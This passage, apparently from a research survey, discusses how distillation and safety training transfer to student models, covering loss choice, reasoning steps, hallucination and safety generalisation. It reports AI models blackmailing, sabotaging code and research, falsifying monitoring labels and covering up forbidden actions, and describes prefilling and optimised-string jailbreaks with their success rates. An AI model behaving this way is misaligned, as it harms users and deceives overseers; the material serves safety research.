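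The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the loss matters than it does about why. It used one random seed and a learning rate about a thirtieth of the one used to train the teachers on their facts, so the results might differ with other settings. A loss called ToDi, which mixes forward and reverse KL in different proportions for each possible token, did better than either alone on Qwen, with 64.3% on held-out look-ups and 86.4% on unseen trees. Another mixture scored only 9.1% on the look-ups.

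The success with trees is striking because the student, Qwen3-4B, initially solved only 0.45% of the trees whose shapes it would later train on, and only 1.45% when it had 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning would have had few correct answers to reward, but on-policy distillation corrects the student at the token where it picks the wrong number. Unlike a table entry, which appears nowhere in the text, the right number is usually in the question or an earlier step, so the student has only a few candidates to choose from.

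In one written solution, a student without the facts kept the steps in the correct order but wrote wrong numbers. In another, a student without the skill looked up every number correctly but worked through the tree from left to right as if it were a chain. The weight changes for facts and for skills were nearly orthogonal, so the two did not seem to compete for the same capacity.

Tang and Yang also tried ordinary language, with weaker results. They trained one teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, which it then answered with 84.55% accuracy. A student with 4 billion weights scored 11.25% before learning from this teacher and 9.64% afterwards. A second teacher raised the same student's score on competition mathematics from 17.41% to 23.88%, which is 13 more problems out of 201. They did not report forward KL on the questions about 2026, so their results don't show whether it would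 have taught the student these facts, as it did the tables. "Not new knowledge" is too strong as a general rule, because they also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which on-policy self-distillation did add facts, using a copy of the student with the new information in its prompt as the teacher.

### What counts as new knowledge

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. It examines why distillation raised pass@k at every $k$ in Yue and colleagues' experiments when reinforcement learning did not. A strong teacher's solutions contain a way of reasoning and may also contain mathematics new to the student.

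To isolate the reasoning, the researchers took a student with 1.5 billion weights and kept only the training problems that it could solve at least once in 256 attempts. They trained it on a stronger model's correct solutions to these problems, assuming these would teach it no new mathematics. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 60% to 68%, but the untrained model caught up with it when given enough attempts. Some of the hardest problems also became harder for the student. After training, it never solved 7 of the 18 problems that the untrained model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts.

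Kim and colleagues compared this student with DeepSeek's distilled version of the same starting model, a version trained on 800,000 responses. With 256 attempts per problem, DeepSeek's version still solved more of AIME 2025 than the starting model, 70.0% against 56.7%, and the starting model's score stayed the same with 512 attempts. They conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge.

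The evidence for "only" is weak. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference is four problems, 21 against 17. Nobody measured what either student knew. DeepSeek's version also had a different teacher and more than 26 times as many demonstrations, and its training problems were not limited to those the student could already solve.

The number of demonstrations is probably not all that matters, however. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 920 past AIME problems. About 15% of the solutions had wrong answers. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. The best of three models trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning scored 50.6%, after training on 17,000 problems. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to more flexible reasoning, in which the student tries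 several approaches and identifies its own mistakes. When they stopped it from writing words such as "wait" and "alternatively", its score fell but remained comparable, so it had learned more than the use of those words.

With eight attempts per problem, the student's score rose from 46.9% to 82.7%. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results, which used 256 attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts and is almost certain to do so in 256. Better reasoning could therefore produce a large gain at eight attempts without making any problem newly solvable at 256.

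A student can improve by training with a teacher on problems the teacher fails to solve. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) assembled 7,000 mathematics problems that two teachers both failed and 7,000 that both solved, giving each teacher one attempt per problem. They then ran on-policy distillation on each set. The table shows each student's average gain in points across six competition tests.

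| Student | Teacher | Problems both teachers failed | Problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Same size, with further reinforcement learning | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 7 billion weights, trained like the student | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 billion weights, with further reinforcement learning | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 billion weights, trained like the student | +1.2 | +0.2 |

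A teacher that failed on a problem once might have solved it on another attempt. The comparison still shows that the choice of teacher mattered, while the teacher's success on the training problems made little difference.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the student learns when to consider several continuations and when to commit to one, as a good reasoner does. They measured this by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. To test the idea, they built an artificial teacher for R1-Distill-1.5B. It ranked the possible tokens exactly as the untrained student did, so it could not teach the student to prefer any new token, but they adjusted the temperature at each position until its entropy matched that of the successful teacher. After 100 training steps, the student still gained 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 from the successful teacher.

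These findings conflict less than they seem to from the titles, because "knowledge" means something different in each. Tang and Yang use it for arbitrary associations that a model can only memorise, while Kim and colleagues use it for whatever makes a previously unsolvable problem solvable. The methods also differ, as Kim and colleagues used SFT, which minimises forward KL, the better loss for learning facts.

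The tree experiment still conflicts with the results of Kim and colleagues on one point. It greatly increased what students could solve in 32 attempts without giving them new facts, so new facts cannot be necessary in general. Kim and colleagues probably saw no such gain because they removed every problem the student never solved, including those that would have revealed a missing skill. For safety training, this suggests finding out what the student lacks before collecting more demonstrations. A student that does not recognise the name of a dangerous chemical needs different training from one that recognises it but fails to connect it with an earlier message.

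### Written steps as a larger family

Tang and Yang's student models could write out all seven steps. If they had to give only the final answer, a transformer's fixed depth would also limit how much serial computation they could do.

Theorists describe this limit with classes of circuits. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ allows only gates with two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. (The smaller class AC⁰, mentioned earlier, applies when numerical precision is constant.)

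*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the shell game as an example of a problem that probably lies beyond this limit. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and someone swaps them two at a time:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| Positions 2 and 5 | BECDA |
| Positions 1 and 3 | CEBDA |
| Positions 4 and 5 | CEBAD |

An assistant has the same problem if it must delete the oldest of five files after a script has swapped their names many times. Finding the final order is NC¹-complete, so if TC⁰ could solve it, TC⁰ could solve every problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer of fixed depth can give the final order for swap sequences of every length without intermediate steps.

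That assumption is widely believed but unproved. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, does not include it among the theoretical computer science results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by October 7, 2026.

Writing down the order after each swap removes the difficulty, because the model can read the previous order from the text. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so the model needs to know only 1,200 cases to write each new line, however long the game lasts. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) cites proofs that the same approach works for every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input.

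*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, found that a logarithmic number of reasoning steps adds little, while a linear number adds real power on serial problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that widening the model also helps little, because a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input's length. For serial problems, a developer therefore gains more by letting the student write out its reasoning steps than by making it wider.

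Depth helps, which limits what the theorem implies in practice. A model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. If each round needed only a few layers, a few dozen layers would cover games of that length. The theorem shows that any given model fails at some length, but it doesn't establish whether that length is 20 swaps or 20 million. If a student fails at 20 swaps, the cause is probably a training problem.

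*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies whether transformers learn to solve such tracking problems step by step, and whether they can then solve them on longer inputs than they were trained on.

### Answers, full traces and rewritten solutions

For long enough serial problems, a student therefore needs demonstrations that include the steps as well as the final answers. But written steps cannot supply a fact the student lacks. Tang and Yang's student models, for example, wrote every step and still filled in the wrong digits.

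Most refusals need little serial computation, so this argument does not support including full reasoning traces in every safety demonstration. In the STAR-1 experiments, ordinary chat models became safer when the demonstrations left out the reasoning. Small student models can also do worse with long traces than with short ones.

Even a full solution may omit steps that the student needs. Human experts write for human readers, who can fill in a routine calculation or see why an angle must be acute. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) collected human solutions to 417 competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter student had failed to solve in 32 attempts. SFT on these solutions made the student worse at new problems. Giving it only the final answers and training it on the derivations it then wrote also made it worse.

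Their method has the student rewrite the solutions first:

1. A frozen copy of the student reads the expert's solution and writes a more detailed one in its own way.
2. For students that already reason at length, the student proposes each token without seeing the solution, and the copy replaces the token only if it finds it too unlikely. This keeps the student's usual habits, such as checking its work.
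3. Training moves the student towards the copy that has read the whole solution, and away from another copy that has read only a list of its intermediate results.

The last step addresses a fault in the rewritten solutions, which is that a model that already has the next result may distort its derivation to reach it. A copy that has only the results is especially prone to this, so training the model away from that copy discourages such distortions. Ordinary SFT on the same rewritten solutions raised scores on the training problems but did less well on new ones.

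With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the full method raised pass@128 by up to 31%, and students that reasoned at length needed about half as many tokens for the same performance. These students could evidently learn the experts' ideas, but not in the form the experts had written them. Mendes and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, using the method to teach models to reason about refusals and privacy policies. A safety version would need its own way of detecting distorted arguments, since a model can also justify a refusal badly.

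### Facts the student does not know

When a demonstration relies on a fact the student lacks, the student may learn to assert things without knowing them. Gekhman and colleagues showed this in 2024 in controlled experiments with questions a model must answer from memory. According to the summary in *PRISM* (2026), models became more prone to fabricate as they eventually learned the unfamiliar examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews a finding from the same year that this tendency grows with the share of new facts in the training data.

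A calculation shows how the loss can encourage this. Suppose a teacher answers questions about people's birthplaces, which are spread evenly over 100 towns. The teacher almost always names the right town. It says it doesn't know with probability 0.001 and names each wrong town with probability 0.000001. A student that knows none of the answers, and cannot learn them, has to treat every question alike.

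As with several teachers, forward KL leads such a student to an arithmetic average, here over all the questions. The student admits ignorance once in 1,000 times and otherwise guesses, and 99% of its guesses are wrong. Reverse KL leads it to the normalised geometric average, which makes it admit ignorance about 90% of the time. Forward KL, which worked better for teaching facts, is therefore more dangerous when the teaching fails. But reverse KL has this advantage only if the teacher gives an admission of ignorance a higher probability than each wrong town. If the probabilities are equal, the student guesses about 99% of the time under either loss.

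Changing the demonstrations may be simpler than changing the loss. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also cites a finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses that their training paired with unfamiliar examples. If that is right, a developer could find the prompts that the student cannot answer and train it on demonstrations that admit ignorance for those prompts, even when the teacher knows the answer.

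*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) finds a second cause of fabrication, which is that new facts interfere with similar ones the student had already learned. After a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new names were meaningless codes, the model could learn many such facts without this effect. Training a model to admit ignorance would not prevent these errors, because they involve facts it had already learned.

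The remedy depends on whether the student needs the new facts. For cases where it does, the same work found that self-distillation, which keeps the student's output probabilities close to what they were, let it learn the new facts and keep the old ones. For cases where it does not, freezing some of the weights protected the old facts while the student still learned the task. Another option is to remove unfamiliar material from the demonstrations. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several existing methods, which it treats as approximations to this ideal. It also cites evidence that the harm appears at the level of single claims, so a filter applied to whole responses could miss one unfamiliar statement in an otherwise familiar refusal.

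## Whether safe behaviour is harder to learn from a teacher than the task itself

Most experiments on what students learn from teachers use mathematics or puzzles, where the teacher only has to demonstrate how to reach the right answer. An agent must also avoid doing harm while it completes its task, and what counts as harm often depends on the task. A student that has learned to ask before deleting a customer's record may not ask before merging two records, even though merging can lose the same information. If such failures are common, results from mathematics overstate how well distillation teaches safety.

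Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, ask whether these failures come from poor training methods or from the nature of safety itself. They compare a safe teacher with an "unsafe" one, which carries out the same tasks but ignores safety, and measure how closely a student copies each on tasks it has never seen. They consider two kinds of safe behaviour. Risk avoidance means staying out of situations marked as dangerous, as when a drone keeps clear of restricted airspace. Risk handling means coping when something goes wrong, such as a sudden gust of wind.

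### Safe and unsafe controllers

Their theory covers risk handling in a linear system,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the controller's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance. Each step costs $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, so the controller pays for letting the state drift from zero and also for acting. In a heating system, $x_t$ could hold each room's distance from its target temperature. The task is the matrix $Q$, which sets how much each kind of drift matters, and everything else stays fixed.

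Both teachers multiply the state by a matrix to get the action. The unsafe teacher's matrix, $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, minimises the average cost when disturbances are random with mean zero. The safe teacher's matrix, $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, minimises the cost under the worst sequence of disturbances whose total energy is within a fixed limit. Control theorists call this $H_\infty$ robustness.

The student has to learn a function from tasks to controllers. The Lipschitz constant of such a function is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task:

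$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \ne Q_2} \frac{\|K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\|_F}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|_F}.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the constant is 2, tasks that differ by 0.1 have controllers that differ by at most 0.2, so a student that knows the controller for one task also knows a lot about the controllers for nearby tasks. If the constant is 200, the bound rises to 20, and the student can infer very little about them.

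Slutzky and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\; \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where these norms measure the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The factor $\alpha$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the direction in which the state persists longest is also the one in which actions are strongest and cheapest.

The proof bounds the two constants separately. The unsafe controller depends on the solution of an equation called the Riccati equation. If $A$ is small enough, that solution moves only a limited distance when $Q$ changes, which gives

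$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}) \le 2\|A\|\|B\|\|R^{-1}\|(1 + 2\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|).$$

For the safe controller, the proof assumes that the fixed matrices are symmetric and commute. For some tasks, the problem then splits into one-dimensional problems with exact solutions, and differentiating one of these solutions gives a lower bound. In simulations with random four-dimensional systems, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even when the systems did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

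### The one-dimensional case

We can work out both controllers by hand when the state is a single number. Let $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, let each step cost $q x_t^2 + u_t^2$, and let the action be $u_t = -g x_t$. The gain $g$ is then the controller's only free parameter, and $q$ specifies the task.

The safe controller has to prepare for the worst disturbance, which here is a long, steady push. For gains up to $a$, the cost per unit of disturbance energy is $(q + g^2)/(1 - a + g)^2$, and this is smallest at $g = q/(1-a)$. When that value exceeds $a$, the best gain is $a$ itself, which cancels the old state completely at each step so that disturbances cannot build up. So

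$$g_{\text{safe}} = \min\left(\frac{q}{1-a},\; a\right), \qquad g_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{a p}{1+p} \;\text{ with }\; p = q + \frac{a^2 p}{1+p}.$$

The steepest slopes are $1/(1-a)$ for the safe gain and $a/(1-a^2)$ for the unsafe gain. Their ratio is $(1+a)/a$, which is always more than 2 and is 11 when $a = 0.1$.

Suppose a student trains on the tasks $q = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$, copies its teacher perfectly on all three, and draws straight lines between them. With $a = 0.1$, the gains are:

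| Task $q$ | In training? | Unsafe teacher | Its student | Safe teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | No | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

On the unseen task, the safe teacher's student is off by 0.082 and the unsafe teacher's student by 0.002. Adding $q = 0.09$ to the training tasks would remove the safe student's error, but the developer would have to know that the safe controller changes most between 0 and 0.09. Otherwise, they would need closely spaced tasks everywhere. To keep the worst-case error below a given size, the spacing must be inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant 11 times as large therefore requires 11 times as many training tasks if tasks vary in one respect, and 121 times as many if they vary in two.

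Slutzky and colleagues point out that the factor in their theorem can be arbitrarily large, but it never exceeds $1/(2\|A\|)$, so it becomes large only when $A$ is small and the system settles with almost no control. In the one-dimensional case, the safe slope approaches 1 as $a$ shrinks, while the unsafe slope approaches 0. The ratio grows because the unsafe controller hardly depends on the task, rather than because the safe one becomes very hard to learn.

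The factor can also be less than 1, in which case the theorem doesn't establish that the safe controller is harder to learn. At $a = 0.2$, the factor is 0.83, although the true ratio is 6.

### Two meanings of "representation"

This result arises because the training tasks are not varied enough. The student has enough capacity, since its family contains both controllers. The theory also assumes that the student matches its teacher exactly on every training task, which rules out too few demonstrations per task and a failure to find good weights as causes.

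Representation still matters in another sense, as the internal encoding that determines which tasks the student treats as similar. This is separate from whether the student can represent the teacher's policy, which it cannot do when that policy lies outside Π. If the student in the example encoded each task as $s = \min(q/0.9,\, 0.1)$ instead of $q$, the safe gain would equal $s$. Two training tasks with different values of $s$ would then be enough to determine the whole line, even though the student could express exactly the same policies as before.

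Slutzky and colleagues suggest training models to encode tasks and safety requirements in ways that simplify the relation between them, but they have not tested this. They also conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. This follows if the subset omits the tasks where safe behaviour changes, but it is not a reason to avoid adding more varied tasks.

Safety doesn't always make the function steeper, either. A teacher that refuses every request gives the same response to every task, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. Safe behaviour becomes harder to learn when the safe action depends on details of the task that would not otherwise matter. This is common for agents with tools. It is rare for openly harmful requests, which may be why a thousand demonstrations were enough to make STAR-1's students refuse them.

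### Linear systems, a quadcopter and customer records

Slutzky and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. The first was the linear system, now with ten dimensions. In one version the student matched its teacher exactly on the training tasks, and in the other it learned from a finite sample.

The second was a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. Its state was 12 numbers giving position, tilt and their rates of change, and each action set the thrust of each rotor. The task was to reach a target position. The student was a three-layer neural network. One safe teacher avoided a fixed set of randomly placed cubes, and another had trained against a force that an adversary chose to do the most damage. The unsafe teacher flew to the target without accounting for the cubes or the force.

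In the third setting, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to create and edit records in a text version of a customer-management website. GPT-5.2 was both the safe and the unsafe teacher, but only the safe teacher's prompt listed safety requirements, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses.

The table gives the average distance between the student's outputs and the teacher's. The settings use different scales, so only figures within the same setting are comparable.

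| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, exact fit | Safe | 0 | 1,265.5 |
| | Unsafe | 0 | 14.2 |
| Linear system, finite sample | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018.1 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| | Safe, resists force | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
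| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On training tasks, the error with the safe teacher was at most about 2.2 times the error with the unsafe one. On new tasks, the error was about 90 to 120 times as large with the safe teacher in the linear system, 6 to 8 times as large for the quadcopter, and 1.5 times as large for customer records.

These figures measure imitation, not safety. Slutzky and colleagues chose imitation error because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable, which would make comparing rewards misleading. But a student can meet a safety standard without copying its teacher. For example, a quadcopter that passes a cube on the left when its teacher passes on the right has a large imitation error but is still safe. The gap in safety may therefore be smaller than the gap in imitation.

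The customer-records result also has two possible explanations that do not involve the Lipschitz constant. First, the safe teacher read the safety requirements and the student did not, so on a new kind of task the student had to guess which requirements applied. Second, the student was already an instruction-following model before training, so on a new task its existing behaviour was probably closer to the unsafe teacher's than to the safe teacher's. Giving the student the same list of requirements would test the first explanation. The second applies only to students that start with relevant behaviour, so it cannot explain the results with the linear system.

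### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Refusing an openly harmful request is a simple function of the request, and a model can learn it by changing very little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that this ease is a weakness. The paper compared versions of two older models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, that had only general training with versions that also had safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

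Most of the model's safety comes from the opening words of its refusals. The Llama model without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. The same opening lowered the rate for the Gemma model without safety training from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore look safe after training that raises the probability of a few opening words. Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the models with and without safety training at each token of a harmful response, and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

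In the extreme case, training lowers the probability of the first harmful token to 0 but leaves the rest of the harmful response at probability 1 given that token. The whole response then has probability 0, so ordinary testing would find nothing wrong, but an attacker who can write the first token gets the rest of the response. When Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained Llama model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful one, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

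Ordinary demonstrations do not correct this, because the refusals in them begin at the first word. Reinforcement learning does not correct it either, because once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

Qi and colleagues filled the gap with 256 artificial demonstrations. Each one paired a harmful instruction with a harmful response and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. Otherwise, the training text began with between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful response, then switched abruptly to "I cannot fulfill your request." The researchers also mixed in harmless instructions, paired with the model's own original responses, to keep its other behaviour unchanged. The table shows how often attacks on the safety-trained Llama model succeeded on the same 330 instructions.

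| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker writes the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. The architecture had not changed, so the original weakness was not due to a lack of capacity. The original safety training had not specified what to do after a bad start, and a few hundred examples taught the model much of what was missing. On-policy methods such as OPSA can train on the student's own bad starts instead of artificial ones, provided that the student still produces some.

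The model with deeper refusals was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, as was the original Llama model, whose rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps on 100 harmful examples. A separate remedy penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens much more than changes to later ones. With this penalty, full fine-tuning on the same examples left the original model with a harmful response rate of only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. Restricting mainly the first five tokens was enough to preserve the model's refusals, which is further evidence that they depended heavily on their opening words.

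### Training data near the test and far from it

Qi and colleagues' examples extended refusals further into a response. Extending safe behaviour to a new kind of situation is harder, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly all of that model's safety training data was ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the lack of safety data involving tools explains most of its misconduct as an agent. They suggest that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model behaves the way its pretraining text portrays AIs, and much of the text about AIs is science fiction. In one of their tests, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

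The tests gave the model chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on transcripts of invented scenarios with the same structure had already lowered its misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues compared these transcripts with a set they call "difficult advice", in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, with no tools and nothing to gain, only gave advice.

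| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Look-alike scenarios without misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best look-alike data with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also generalised better, and the model trained on it had the best overall score on a broader automated audit of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that look-alike training lowered misconduct in the tests but not on audits that did not resemble the training data. They consider this risky because the tests then give less warning of a problem that mostly remains.

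Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such look-alike scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the experiments.

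The explanations in the advice data's responses seem to have mattered more than how much its situations differed from the test. Claude wrote these responses in several stages, and in the last it rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on the same kind of advice without that final rewrite left misconduct at 19%, close to where it started.

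Other material that taught reasons or character also improved behaviour in situations it did not cover. Training a model that had received only general training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. More varied training evidently helped too, even when the variety was superficial. In a reinforcement learning experiment, adding tool descriptions to harmful chat requests made the model's behaviour in the agent tests improve faster, even though the tools were of no use for those requests.

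This fits the idea that a student needs a better encoding of its tasks. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may come to see a similarity between a dilemma about a copyright dispute and one about its own shutdown. But Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour rather than encodings, and they say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey is judging from experience rather than measurement, but Anthropic had been using the May methods on its models since Claude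 Opus 4.5.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues caution that a rate of zero on their tests does not rule out misconduct elsewhere, and misconduct did appear in new tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring and coaching whistleblowers.

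There is also evidence that safety training can carry over well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to correct ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits of the model's behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, each search targeted one failure that researchers already knew how to measure, so the result is more encouraging about known failures in new settings than about failures nobody has thought to test.

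### Habits from the base model and from the teacher

If a model reverts to its earlier behaviour in situations its safety training did not cover, a stronger teacher may not help much. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. They used deliberative alignment, which produces demonstrations much as STAR-1 did. A reasoning teacher writes them with a safety policy in its prompt, a classifier discards the unsafe ones, and the student never sees the policy. They drew prompts from the same collection of about 41,000 as STAR-1 and trained the students using rank-32 adapters.

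Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Some strong teachers did poorly with particular students, even when teacher and student had started from the same model. These differences remained after further reinforcement learning. The teacher's size mattered more for the student's general ability than for its safety. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

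The students could often write safe responses with the weights they had, but they did not do so consistently. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. In many cases where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe.

The student's unsafe responses were also closer to those of its base model, the student before training, than its safe responses were. They had a lower KL divergence from the base model, and the two models' activations at the last token were more alike. Pathmanathan and Huang used this similarity to choose among the eight responses. The table shows the percentage by which each selection rule reduced successful attacks compared with taking a single sample, averaged over all teacher-student pairs. A negative number means that more attacks succeeded.

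| Rule for choosing | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Loss in school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% |
| Most confident response | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% | −6.0% |
| Least like the base model, by KL divergence | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | 29.8% |
| Least like the base model, by activations | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% |

The first three columns of results are collections of attacks and harmful requests. Picking the response in which the student was most confident improved its mathematics slightly but made it far less safe. The student's confidence was a reasonable guide to the right answer in mathematics, but on safety it favoured the old behaviour.

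Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe responses come from the base model, but their evidence is a correlation. A response that skips the new safety reasoning will look more like the base model's, whatever caused the student to skip it. The same classifier filtered the training data and judged the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both. Still, these students fell back on old behaviour in much the way that Kutasov and colleagues describe for Claude Sonnet 4.

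Teachers can also pass on unsafe habits, and these can spread more easily than safe ones. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained with SFT but not reinforcement learning. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test and was often confused about the date. They traced both habits largely to the teacher that wrote the SFT responses. They also report that filtering out responses that show an unwanted habit often works surprisingly poorly.

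For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed both habits from the student, but dropping those prompts did not. This may be because the remaining responses still carried traces of the first teacher's habits, and only examples of different behaviour could counteract them. Engels and Nanda have not identified which features of the data carry the habits. A developer who checks a teacher's demonstrations one at a time could therefore find nothing unsafe and still train an unsafe student.

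## How to tell which limit binds in a training run

When a student still gives unsafe responses after training on a safe teacher's demonstrations, a developer can look for the cause by changing one part of the training, repeating it and checking whether the student gets safer. If it gets safer with the same set of trainable weights, the original student could already represent a safer policy. If only a larger student does better, the original may have been unable to represent a safer policy, but the larger one may also have started with more knowledge or been easier to train.

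### A hypothetical curve

In this hypothetical example, a developer trains four copies of a student on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 demonstrations. On a safety test, 20%, 14%, 11% and 9.5% of their responses are unsafe. Each doubling halves the distance to 8%, so the formula

$$u(n) = 8 + 12 \cdot \frac{1{,}000}{n}$$

fits all four results, with $u$ in per cent. It predicts 8.75% at 16,000 demonstrations and never less than 8%.

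Four points are weak evidence for a floor. A curve with no floor, which falls by about 22% with each doubling, gives 19.0%, 14.8%, 11.6% and 9.0%. If each rate comes from 1,000 test responses, its standard error is about 1 point, so both curves fit. They would be easy to tell apart at 64,000 demonstrations, where the curve with a floor gives 8.2% and the curve without one gives 4.3%. Testing the existing students on 10,000 prompts would take fewer resources, and if the rates stayed the same, the results would rule out the curve with no floor.

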